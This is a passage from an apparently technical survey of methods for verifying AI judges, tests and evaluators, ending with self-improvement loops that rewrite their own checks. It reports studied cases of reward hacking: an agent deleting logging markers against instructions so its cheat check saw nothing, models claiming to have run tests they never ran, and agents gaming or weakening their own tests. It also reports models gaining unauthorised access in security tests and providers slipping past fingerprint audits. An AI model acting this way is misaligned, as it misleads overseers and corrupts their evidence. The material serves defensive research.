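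Bruckner's single-token fingerprints work without access to the model's weights or output probabilities. The developer repeatedly asks the model for something trivial, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and records how often each answer occurs. The developer then compares these frequencies with those from a service known to run the claimed model. Models have distinctive answer patterns. For example, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often.

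Across 165 models, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3% with the full set of 40 prompts, meaning it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight prompts, or about 120 queries, the rate was 10.6%. Honest differences between providers can increase these errors. In 10 of 34 pairs of services offering the same model, the two services' answers differed more than those of some pairs of different models. Bruckner also excluded models that always reason before answering, which leaves out some possible judges.

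A determined provider may still pass such tests. Bruckner argues that everyday questions are hard to recognise as an audit and that imitating a model on all of them would amount to running that model. However, in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found that a provider can cheaply adapt a weaker model to pass representative fingerprint checks. Fingerprints also identify only the model, so a provider could run the right model with the wrong rubric and still pass.

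### Re-running a sample of verdicts

Re-running an evaluation checks the work that produced the verdict instead of a separate set of test questions. Karvonen and colleagues largely remove the variation between a language model's runs by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed.

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score $\ell$. The sampling software adds random noise $g$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes the noise, so a checker with the same model, prompt, settings and seed should nearly always pick the same token. If the provider returned token $c$ and the checker would have picked $v$, the gap between them is

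$$\text{gap} = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

The gap is zero when the tokens match, which happened for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. Rounding differences between machines cause a few small gaps, while a different model causes more gaps or larger ones. With a false alarm rate of 1% or less, the method detected a 4-bit copy of the model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model on mixed hardware, the standard version of the method failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 where 1.0 was expected.

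Checking takes less compute than generating the text did, because the checker can process all the tokens at once. Checking also verifies the prompt and rubric, since the checker supplies the agreed ones. The developer should look at the gap for the score separately, because a forger who changes 0.4 to 0.9 may alter only one token, and an average over a long critique could hide the change. The developer should also choose the seed. Otherwise, the provider could try different seeds until the judge gives the score the provider wants.

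The provider can't prepare for these checks if the developer chooses which verdicts to re-run after receiving them. If the provider falsifies 1% of verdicts and re-running a false verdict always exposes it, re-running 300 random verdicts gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. Re-running a verdict requires the judge's weights, so only the owner of a closed model can do it.

A variant compares activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. It needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy but can't confirm that the model generated those tokens. A provider could write "0.9" itself, run the correct model over that text and return matching activations.

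### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model produced an output without revealing the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that binds the provider to them. With each verdict, the provider sends a proof that the committed model computed that verdict from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without special hardware, usually within seconds.

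The proofs take much longer to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one GPU took 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass through a model with 13 billion weights and a 2,048-token input. A judge that answers with one token needs only one forward pass, but proving 10,000 such verdicts would still take that GPU about 93 days.

Proving a longer answer used to mean repeating this work for every token. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once, but the published ones have mostly handled small models. One system proves 174 tokens a minute for a model with 124 million weights and 86 for one with 270 million. Attestable, a company, reports a much higher rate of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, which would be fast enough for many judges. However, noze points out that as of mid-August 2026 Attestable had not named its proof system or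 released anything that would let others repeat the test. Without those details, nobody else can review what a valid proof rules out.

Proving only part of the computation is faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. Each check covers only one path, so it may miss errors elsewhere.

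Even a full proof has limits. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured work with whole-number or fixed-point versions of a model, which may behave slightly differently from the original. The developer also needs a trustworthy source for the commitment. Otherwise, the provider could commit to a cheaper model and prove that the cheaper model ran correctly.

### Choosing a method

If a judge's weights are public, the developer can avoid much of this problem by running the judge without an outside provider. It can also use an outside service for speed and re-run a sample to check the service's verdicts. For a closed judge, attestation is currently the most practical way to prove which model and rubric ran, but the provider has to offer it. Text tests and fingerprints help spot careless substitution.

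| Method | What a successful check shows | Whom or what the developer must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature alone | The key holder issued the verdict | The key holder's statement about the model and rubric | Negligible |
| Attestation | The approved program, model and rubric started, and the program reported this output | The hardware manufacturer, the measured code and the approved list | 3–15% of throughput on an H100 |
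| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model computed this output from this input | The proof system and the source of the commitment | About 13 minutes per pass for a 13-billion-weight model |
| Re-running with a shared seed | The sampled verdicts fit the agreed model, prompt, rubric and settings | The developer's own copy of the model | One pass over each sampled verdict |
| Text test with the model's weights | The responses contain few signs of another model | The provider not to treat audits differently | 200 requests, under $0.16, plus GPU time |
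| Single-token fingerprint | The model answers like the claimed one | A reference service, and the provider not to recognise or imitate the test | About 120 requests for a 10.6% error rate |

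## Tests and graders written by models

Attestation can prove that the approved test program scored the patch for task 17. But if a language model wrote that program, the approved version includes any mistakes the model made. Suppose the model misread the bug report when it wrote the ten hidden tests. The tests run exactly as approved and the verdict of 0.4 is authentic, but it measures how well the patch fits the model's misreading.

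The model that writes a test may also have a stake in the result. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improvement systems in which an agent creates both its own training tasks and the programs that score its attempts. Such an agent could raise its reward by writing easier tests, without tampering with anything after approval.

### From questions to scoring programs

Language models were already writing evaluation questions in 2022. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, produced 154 datasets that test for behaviours such as flattery and a stated wish to avoid shutdown. For many of these datasets, the process had three steps:

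1. A language model wrote statements that someone with a given trait would agree or disagree with.
2. A model scored how well each statement fitted its intended label, and the researchers kept the best ones.
3. Crowdworkers rated samples for relevance and checked the labels. They agreed with 90–100% of the labels, sometimes more often than with those in comparable human-written datasets.

On these questions, larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's views. The crowdworkers could confirm that a question was relevant and its label correct, but not that a model's answer predicts what the model would do.

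A person can check a question like this by reading it, but models now also write rubrics, training environments and scoring programs, which are harder to check. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates rubrics without human labels. The system samples several rubrics, keeps the one that best distinguishes between example answers, and then adds and removes criteria. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a small model trained with these rubrics did 4.5% better than one trained with rubrics from the strongest competing generator.

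*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) compared model-written and expert rubrics on HealthBench. Changes that made an answer worse under one rubric usually made it worse under the other, but improvements carried over very little. For this task, model-written rubrics were therefore more useful for catching bad answers than for guiding a model towards better ones.

For coding tasks, *The Verification Horizon* describes a pipeline that takes bug fixes and their tests from GitHub and builds an environment and a scoring script around them. The script must fail on the unfixed code and pass on the fixed code, and an agent repairs any script that doesn't. The tests may still not match the written instructions, so another model checks whether they do. Compared with human labels, its judgements reached at best 76% precision and 87% recall.

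### How Veritas writes evaluators

Most tasks collected from real use have no evaluator, so a self-improvement loop can't use them until someone writes one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, built a system that does this automatically. It adds three mechanisms to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent:

- An evidence header lists what the evaluator will be able to see when it scores an attempt. Without this list, an agent may write checks for things that will no longer be there. If a database record can settle a requirement, the conversation can't overrule it. If no evidence can settle a requirement, the evaluator leaves it unchecked.
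- A library of 19,603 domain rules supplies requirements that the task doesn't state. For example, an airline may have rules about free baggage. The agent looks up the relevant rules and ignores the rest.
- Nine authoring principles replace the tests that a programmer would normally run, because there are no attempts yet on which to try the evaluator. One principle is to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong, such as checking the type of an error and not its exact message.

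In one task, a bank's agent had to verify a customer's identity. An evaluator written by OpenCode alone accepted a run because the customer had mentioned a date of birth in the conversation, even though there was no record of the verification. The evaluator from Veritas checked the database and rejected the run.

Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of generated evaluators with those of each benchmark's official evaluator. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

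$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. If both evaluators pass half the attempts and agree on 90% of them, kappa is 0.8. A missing verdict counted as an error. All the systems in this comparison used the same language model, GLM-5.2:

| Benchmark | Best of seven ordinary coding agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
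| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas did best on all four benchmarks, but the leads are small and each figure comes from one run. On τ²-bench, two runs of Claude Code, the strongest ordinary agent, differed by 0.083, which is more than Veritas's lead. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks that had enough results.

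The differences among the seven ordinary agents are much larger. On τ²-bench, their scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 with the same model. One can therefore tell little about a test's quality from the model that wrote it without also knowing which agent software the model used.

### Generated evaluators mostly reject correct work

On Terminal-Bench, the evaluators from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, but they rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing. Official evaluators more often erred by accepting inadequate work. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the official checks gave full marks to a reference patch with one block of changes removed. On 23 airline tasks in τ²-bench, an agent that did nothing received full marks.

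Part of this contrast arises because Zhang and colleagues compared evaluators only on tasks where the official evaluator accepted the reference solution, which excludes some official evaluators that are too strict. When developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024, they flagged 61.1% for official tests that might reject valid solutions.

*VerifierBench* found the same tendency in evaluators that 19 models generated for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the evaluators accepted 21–70% of valid solutions and rejected 79–96% of invalid ones. Three researchers worked on both studies, so the results aren't fully independent. But *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites separate work that found a similar problem, with only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepting correct patches and rejecting incorrect ones.

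Most of the false rejections in *VerifierBench* came from evaluators that rejected every attempt, right or wrong. In one banking task, the evaluator rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless, permitted query that was missing from its list of permitted tools.

The agents that wrote the evaluators had tested them, but the tests often relied on the same assumptions as the evaluators. Yin and colleagues examined 16 evaluators with unjustified checks. In eight cases, the agent had tried only solutions that the check happened to allow. For example, an evaluator for the plotting library Matplotlib prohibited changes to a folder that a valid fix could modify, and the agent's trial fixes all changed other folders. In the other eight cases, the agent submitted the evaluator without ever seeing a correct solution pass.

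### What these errors do in training

GPT-6 Astra wrote the best evaluators in the main comparison. They accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and 5.4% of invalid ones, so a valid solution earned 0.62 more reward on average than an invalid one. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, random errors scale the training signal by this difference. If these evaluators' errors were random, the signal would be at 62% of its full strength, and the main effect would be slower training.

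The errors in *VerifierBench* weren't random. In a separate batch of evaluators written by GPT-6 Astra, about a third rejected everything. An agent learns nothing from a task with such an evaluator because every attempt scores zero, but it may get a nearly full signal from other tasks.

An evaluator that rejects some correct work can also teach the agent an irrelevant habit. In one experiment in the survey, a model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker wrongly rejected answers in English.

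False acceptances are usually more dangerous than false rejections in a training loop. If an agent can find and repeat whatever makes an evaluator accept wrong work, training reinforces that behavior, and the agent's real performance can collapse while its reward rises. The studies don't establish that model-written tests will still err toward rejection when an agent trains on its own tests, because the models that wrote the tests in those studies gained nothing from the verdicts.

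The tendency also doesn't extend to everything a model contributes to evaluation. Gupta and Joshi report that language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none. Model-written rubrics can also be too lenient. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of training agents for safety, rubrics revised by people were generally stricter than those written by models.

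### Repairing evaluators automatically

Models can also repair existing evaluators. In their work on weak-to-strong hardening, Zeng and colleagues use a weaker model to protect evaluators from stronger ones:

1. Software runs the reference solution in a disposable environment and records which files change. It uses this record to move the evaluator into a separate environment with an initial, deliberately broad handoff.
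2. An attacking model reads the evaluator's code and gets three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
3. If an attack succeeds, another model proposes a repair to the evaluator, the agent's environment or the handoff.
4. Three checks protect honest work. A reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken the tests or change the task, every known legitimate solution must still pass, and a new solver without hints must still be able to complete the task.
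5. The attacker then tries to defeat the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna carried out this loop at a cost of about $1.45 per task. Three stronger models then attacked the results. The table gives success rates before and after the repair loop, starting from evaluators that already had their own environment:

| Attacker | Attacks, evaluator unknown | Attacks, evaluator known | Honest attempts |
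|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.9% → 7.8% | 89.9% → 49.3% | 91.2% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.1% → 12.1% | 96.1% → 63.1% | 94.4% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.9% → 8.2% | 78.4% → 40.2% | 81.4% → 79.1% |

Showing the evaluator's code to the weak attacker made a large difference. When the loop ran without letting the weak attacker see the code, Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 91.2% of its informed attacks.

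Protecting honest work was just as important. Without the three checks, the success rate of these attacks fell further, to 57.5%, but the model's honest success rate also fell, to 71.2%. An evaluator can appear more secure simply by rejecting more work, honest or not, so a developer should measure both rates. Even with the checks, Gemini's honest success rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5% on SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks.

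The repairs had diminishing returns. For Claude Opus 5's informed attacks, the first two rounds achieved more than half of the total reduction. The rates also depend on the judgments of GPT-5.6 Sol, which decided whether each high-scoring attack, including its own, was a cheat. Zeng and colleagues didn't train an agent against the repaired evaluators. Such an agent could make far more attempts than the three per task that each attacker had in each condition.

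### A chain of custody for tests

In criminal cases, a chain of custody records who handled a piece of evidence and when. A similar record for a test would let a developer trace a strange verdict to the test's origin. For task 17, it could contain:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Author | The model, its version, and the agent software and settings |
| Inputs | Hashes of the bug report, the library and the author's instructions, and whether the author saw a correct fix |
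| Trials | Each patch used to try out the tests, with the expected and actual verdicts |
| Reviewer | The person or model that approved the tests |
| Version | A hash of the tests and everything they load |
| Use | Every run and model that the tests scored |

Some systems already implement parts of evaluator authentication. Veritas records a hash of every input, and its code keeps official verdicts away from the authoring agent. The audit in *VerifierBench* links each decision to the exact attempt and evaluator version that produced it. The origin of the inputs also matters. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that contaminated benchmarks can shape how later versions of a self-modifying agent behave on ordinary tasks.

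The model that writes the tests or grader should be different from the agent under test. A model that misreads a bug report may write a wrong patch and tests that accept it. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run that rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising. A different model helps only if it makes different errors. In one study, nine language-model judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. Some of the evidence should therefore come from people, reference solutions or formal proofs.

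### Testing the tests before use

Before using the tests on task 17, the developer can try them on:

- the unfixed library, which must fail
- several correct fixes that differ in method and location, which must all pass
- a correct fix with one necessary change removed, which must fail
- scripted cheats like those in Ghosh's release gate, which must all fail

The developer should also repeat each trial to see whether the verdict changes, and delete one check at a time to see whether any trial patch then gets a different verdict. Yin and colleagues applied procedures like these to 267 existing tasks and excluded 45 because of faults in the official material. In 35 of the 45, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

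Checking a generated program's outputs is often a better way to judge it than reading its code. The generated programs in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used shortcuts that were incomplete in theory but worked on the cases that arose, so judging the code would have been slow and subjective. A mathematically trained researcher judged 177 real outputs without relying on the programs' verdicts.

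If an automated process repairs the tests, the final check should use evidence that the process never saw. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) did this for synthetic websites, using a separately written analyser and manual replay. The share of tasks wrongly classed as feasible fell from 12.4% in the raw environments to 2.3% after repair, so the repairs did more than satisfy the process's own checker.

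### Signing, freezing and rescoring

After the trials, the reviewer can sign the hash of the tests together with the record. The signature shows that someone with the reviewer's key approved this exact version. It doesn't show that the tests measure the right thing or how carefully the reviewer examined them. A signature that also covers the trial patches and their verdicts is more useful because another reviewer can repeat the trials.

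The developer should then freeze the approved version for the whole training run. Otherwise, scores from different points in the run aren't comparable, and an agent that can edit its own tests could present a favourable change as a correction.

A frozen test can become less reliable as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi cite an evaluator that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. The developer should therefore keep checking samples of the agent's current work. If the samples reveal a fault in the test, the developer can stop the run, approve a new version of the test and record the change.

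After correcting the tests, the developer needs to recalculate earlier scores. Suppose a good patch for task 17 scored only 0.4 because of a helper function's name. The developer corrects the tests, and a later, slightly worse patch scores 0.9. A loop that compares the two recorded scores will keep the worse patch. If the harness saved the first patch, rescoring it with the corrected tests gives it 1.0.

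Rescoring can't undo training on the old scores. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Removing one protects future runs, but a model that has already trained in it may keep what it learned. If developers record which runs used each test, they can identify the affected models and return to a checkpoint from before the faulty test was used.

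## Loops that rewrite their own tests and evaluators

A developer who freezes the tests for task 17 has to stop the run to correct them. Some self-improvement loops instead let the tests or the evaluator change while the agent improves, because an agent can outgrow a fixed test and some work, such as writing research papers, has no benchmark that scores it directly. The harness can then confirm that a verdict came from the current evaluator, but that evaluator may be worse than the one the developer started with.

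Developers can arrange such a loop in three ways:

- Fixed outside evaluator: the developer chooses the evaluator before the run, and the agent can't change it.
- Self-written tests: the agent edits its tests along with its own program.
- Evolving evaluator: the loop improves the evaluator as well as the agent, and replaces it from time to time.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that a loop can only be as good as the evaluator's signal it uses in place of human judgment. The survey counts 318 papers on self-evaluation, 82% of them posted in 2026.

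### A fixed outside evaluator

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves by editing its own program. The first version is a simple agent built on a language model whose weights never change. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark and adds a feature to its code, and the harness scores the new version on the benchmark. Every version that can still edit code joins the archive, and higher-scoring versions are more likely to be picked. The agent can't change the archive or the rule for picking from it.

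After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, compared with 20% for the original. It also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark not used during the run, against the original's 14.2%. The loop had therefore improved the agent's coding rather than just fitting it to one set of tests.

In another experiment, the same system earned a perfect score of 2 points without solving the problem it was given. Its language model sometimes made up tool use, writing that it had run the tests and they had passed when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. The agent's program recorded real tool calls with special markers, and a checking function searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call.

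One version scored 1.67 with real improvements, such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Another scored 2.0 after only two rounds of changes. It had removed the markers from the logging code, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checking function had nothing to detect.

The checking function was hidden from the agent and worked as written, but it relied on markers that the agent's own program produced. This is reward-input tampering, because the intended evaluator received misleading evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that such behaviour was more frequent when agents could see the checking functions, though they give no rates. A safer design would have the harness record tool calls outside the program that the agent edits.

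### Tests that the agent writes itself

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, gave agents control of their own tests. The agents wrote programs to play five Atari games. Each agent started with a weak program and a few tests, and could edit both in each of ten rounds. The harness also ran the programs in an evaluation hidden from the agents, where the games behaved slightly differently, for example by sometimes repeating the player's previous action.

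Seven models each attempted the five games. In all 35 cases, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, yet 15 of the programs did worse in the hidden evaluation than random play. Six of these were in Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21 and random play averages −20.7, so they were barely worse than random. Others were much worse, such as Qwen3.6-Plus's Space Invaders program, which scored 0.95 on the agent's own tests but 0 in the hidden evaluation, where random play averages 148.

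Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one run on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the program's hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while its pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100%. This mismatch can arise without any intent to cheat, because an agent can make the same mistake in the program and in the tests.

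Guo and colleagues tried two rules for keeping self-written tests reliable. One let agents change their tests only by making them stricter, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, four of the six models did worse under each rule than with no rule. An agent can obey both rules by adding strict tests for rare situations, or by writing a program that beats the trivial one but lacks skills the agent's previous program had.

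### How much self-written evidence can tell

Guo and colleagues also give a limit on any acceptance rule that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let $P_+$ be the probability distribution of that evidence when a new version is at least as good as the current one, and $P_-$ the distribution when it is worse. A rule accepts the new version whenever the evidence falls in some set $E$. Its rate of false rejections, $\alpha$, and its rate of false acceptances, $\beta$, are then

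$$\alpha = 1 - P_+(E) \qquad\qquad \beta = P_-(E)$$

Adding them gives

$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \left[P_+(E) - P_-(E)\right] \geq 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The difference in square brackets can't be larger than this distance.

Suppose good versions pass all the agent's tests 95% of the time, worse versions pass them 75% of the time, and no other evidence separates the two. The pass rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the two error rates of any acceptance rule must add up to at least 80%, and at least one of them must be 40% or more. A rule that accepts every version that passes will wrongly reject 5% of the good versions and wrongly accept 75% of the worse ones. A stricter rule can accept fewer of the worse versions only by rejecting more of the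 good ones.

The limit depends on the distance, so it doesn't show that self-written tests are always useless. If worse versions never passed and good ones always did, the distance would be 1 and the rule could be perfect. An outside check reduces the errors only if its results differ between good and bad versions.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if agents can be arbitrary programs, no acceptance procedure that always finishes can both accept every improvement and reject every other change. Limiting the tests and the number of proposals makes such a guarantee possible, but only for the measured score. The paper also shows that a loop can raise its measured score in every round while the true score falls.

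### A sealed check

Guo and colleagues then added an anchor, which is an evaluation the agent can neither write nor see. They call the resulting method SEAL. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent submits a new program together with its new tests.
2. The harness runs the current program and the new one on hidden games that the developer fixed in advance. The current program scores $b$ and the new one scores $c$.
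3. The harness accepts the new program if it isn't clearly worse:

$$c \geq b - \max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho\,|b|)$$

4. If the harness rejects the program, it restores the last accepted program and its tests.
5. The agent learns only whether the harness accepted or rejected the program.

The subtracted term is the slack, which keeps the harness from rejecting a good program because of a few unlucky games. The parameter $\rho$ makes the slack a share of the current score, and $\delta_{\min}$ sets a minimum. The losses it allows can add up over a long run, because the harness compares each new program only with the latest accepted one. If $\rho$ were 10%, ten programs in a row could each lose a tenth of the score and still pass, leaving about 35% of the original performance. Also comparing each new program with the best earlier version would prevent this.

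The table shows hidden scores on Breakout after the last round. Random play averages 1.7 and people average 30.5. Each figure is the mean of three runs, plus or minus half the gap between the best and the worst run.

| Model | No protection | Sealed check | Sealed check, with its scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
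| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

With the sealed check, GPT-5.5's hidden score rose from 7.4 to 15.2, but its self-score stayed at 1.00, so a developer who saw only the self-scores would not have noticed any difference. The size of each improvement is very uncertain because each figure comes from three runs and the results varied widely. Doubao's best and worst runs with the sealed check were 52 points apart. The direction is more reliable because all six means rose, which would happen by chance about once in 64 experiments if the check made no difference.

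In the last column, the agent also saw the sealed check's numerical scores after a rejection. Five of the six means were lower than when the scores were kept secret, and the sixth was the same. The drop may have occurred because an agent that sees the scores can start to aim at them. For most models, though, the difference is small compared with the spread.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the anchor and how much from undoing bad changes. Guo and colleagues also tested an acceptance rule that used the agent's own tests and restored the previous version after a rejection. In the main experiment, this rule did no better on average than no protection. But in a smaller comparison, where every method received the same number of proposals, it raised the mean score from 7.7 to 13.9. The sealed check did only slightly better, at 15.4.

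An anchor can also rank two programs in the wrong order. In one run, the harness accepted a program that raised the sealed score from 12.7 to 14.2, although its performance on a separate hidden evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The check then rejected 19 later candidates that were much worse. The researchers discovered the mistake only because they had the hidden evaluation, which never influenced the harness's choice of programs. A developer who uses one anchor to make decisions therefore needs another to check whether those decisions are working.

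### Evaluators that evolve with the agent

A fixed anchor can stop an agent from getting worse, but it may be too small, slow or limited to guide every step. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses an anchor to choose an evaluator, which then guides the agent. The system builds on the same idea of an archive, but each entry holds several programs. For coding tasks, these are a coder, a code reviewer that judges the coder's patches, and a meta-agent that edits all the programs in the entry, including itself. The agents can't edit the software that runs the search and computes the scores.

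The search is divided into periods called epochs, and works as follows:

1. Freezing: one reviewer judges every coder's patches for the whole epoch.
2. Proposing: the meta-agents edit their entries, and some of these edits produce new reviewers. An edit might rewrite the reviewer's instructions or let it read the project's code before deciding.
3. Testing: the harness measures the new reviewers on an anchor. For one benchmark, DeepSWE, this was a set of 114 patches, half of which had passed the official tests. The meta-agents see results only from a separate training set.
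4. Replacing: at the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the best anchor score takes over. The current reviewer stays if there is a tie.
5. Erasing: after a replacement, the harness deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. It has the new reviewer judge the saved work again when the search returns to it.

The anchor score is the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for the reviewer's accuracy, so it is deliberately low when there is little evidence about the reviewer. A reviewer that is right about 8 of 10 cases scores 0.53, while one that is right about 75 of 100 scores 0.67. This makes a reviewer less likely to take over just because of a lucky start.

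Erasing old scores prevents the search from comparing scores given under different standards. When Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in place, reviewer replacements eventually stopped, and the search kept returning to the same entries.

### What the evolving evaluators achieved

Iacob and colleagues compared this method with a similar search whose evaluators never changed:

| Work | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
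|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | Unseen tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot (coding) | Unseen tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Research papers | Accepted by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Olympiad proofs | Mean grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are weak evidence. DeepSWE had only 28 unseen tasks, and the scores differ by two tasks, 23 against 21. On Polyglot they differ by three, 119 against 116. Finding the best proof writer also took about four times as much searching as finding the one it beat, and the two methods tied when the amounts of searching were closer.

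The difference in research papers is larger, and the two searches cost about the same. One of the four automated reviewers came from the evolving search, but the acceptance rate still rises from 26% to 42% without that reviewer. No human expert judged the papers, so the writers may have become better at getting papers past automated reviewers without producing better research.

The reviewers' records also make it hard to credit them with the DeepSWE result. The search replaced its reviewer 11 times. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the official tests, so its approval was weak evidence that a patch would pass. The last one accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also accepted only 35% of those that passed. The search produced its best coder after the third replacement, long before this stricter reviewer took over. The coder may have benefited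 in another way, because 83% of the accepted code changes changed code that the coder and reviewer shared, or changed both.

There is clearer evidence that a fixed evaluator can stop being useful. In one run, a single unchanging reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. It could then no longer distinguish better papers from worse ones, so the search had nothing left to improve.

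Iacob and colleagues also used reviewer replacement to correct a bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted these papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. In the evolving search, the harness saved the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted, and gave later reviewers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind of paper, but its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the fixed search's reviewer. The method also assumes that every saved paper should have been rejected, so it can teach a reviewer to reject good AI-written work.

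### If the anchor is weak

This method depends on the anchor, and Iacob and colleagues warn that evaluators can drift from one epoch to the next if the anchor is weak, noisy or biased. If the people who labelled the anchor's patches tended to approve long ones, the loop would promote reviewers that prefer long patches, and the coders would learn to write them. Each replacement would raise the anchor score, so the harness would record steady progress.

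Noise can also let a worse reviewer replace a better one. If each measured score is within $\eta$ of the reviewer's real score on the full anchor, a replacement can be at most $2\eta$ worse than the reviewer it replaces. With $\eta = 0.05$, a reviewer whose real score is 0.70 could replace one whose real score is 0.80. A larger anchor reduces this noise but not bias in the labels.

Even a good anchor, like any frozen test, can become less reliable as the agent improves.

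### When one model both answers and judges

In basic self-rewarding training, the same model writes answers and judges them, and the training algorithm rewards the answers that the model judges to be good. Every update to the model therefore also changes the evaluator, and no external standard checks its judgments. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, by contrast, a reviewer stays fixed while it judges, and it is selected for agreeing with labels that it didn't write.

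Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a model judging an answer without a reference solution rewards how plausible the answer looks. Even when told to work out the problem again, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. A panel of models from three families that had to agree unanimously still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced.

False acceptances fell to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before giving a verdict. This works well if the judge can solve the problem and compare the two answers, as with a sum. On task 17, two correct patches may look completely different, so comparing them wouldn't show whether the agent's patch is right. The method also can't detect an error if the judge makes the same one.

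Training against such judgements can end in collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model trained by majority vote that learned to give the wrong answer "0" because that made agreement easy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while its reward kept increasing, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that its evaluator approved.

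Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the training questions, or even just 1%, prevented that collapse. This is encouraging for developers who can't get many reliable labels. However, the result comes from one kind of training on questions with known answers, and a more capable agent might learn to recognise which questions the evaluator has no answers for.

### How accept and reject answers leak an anchor

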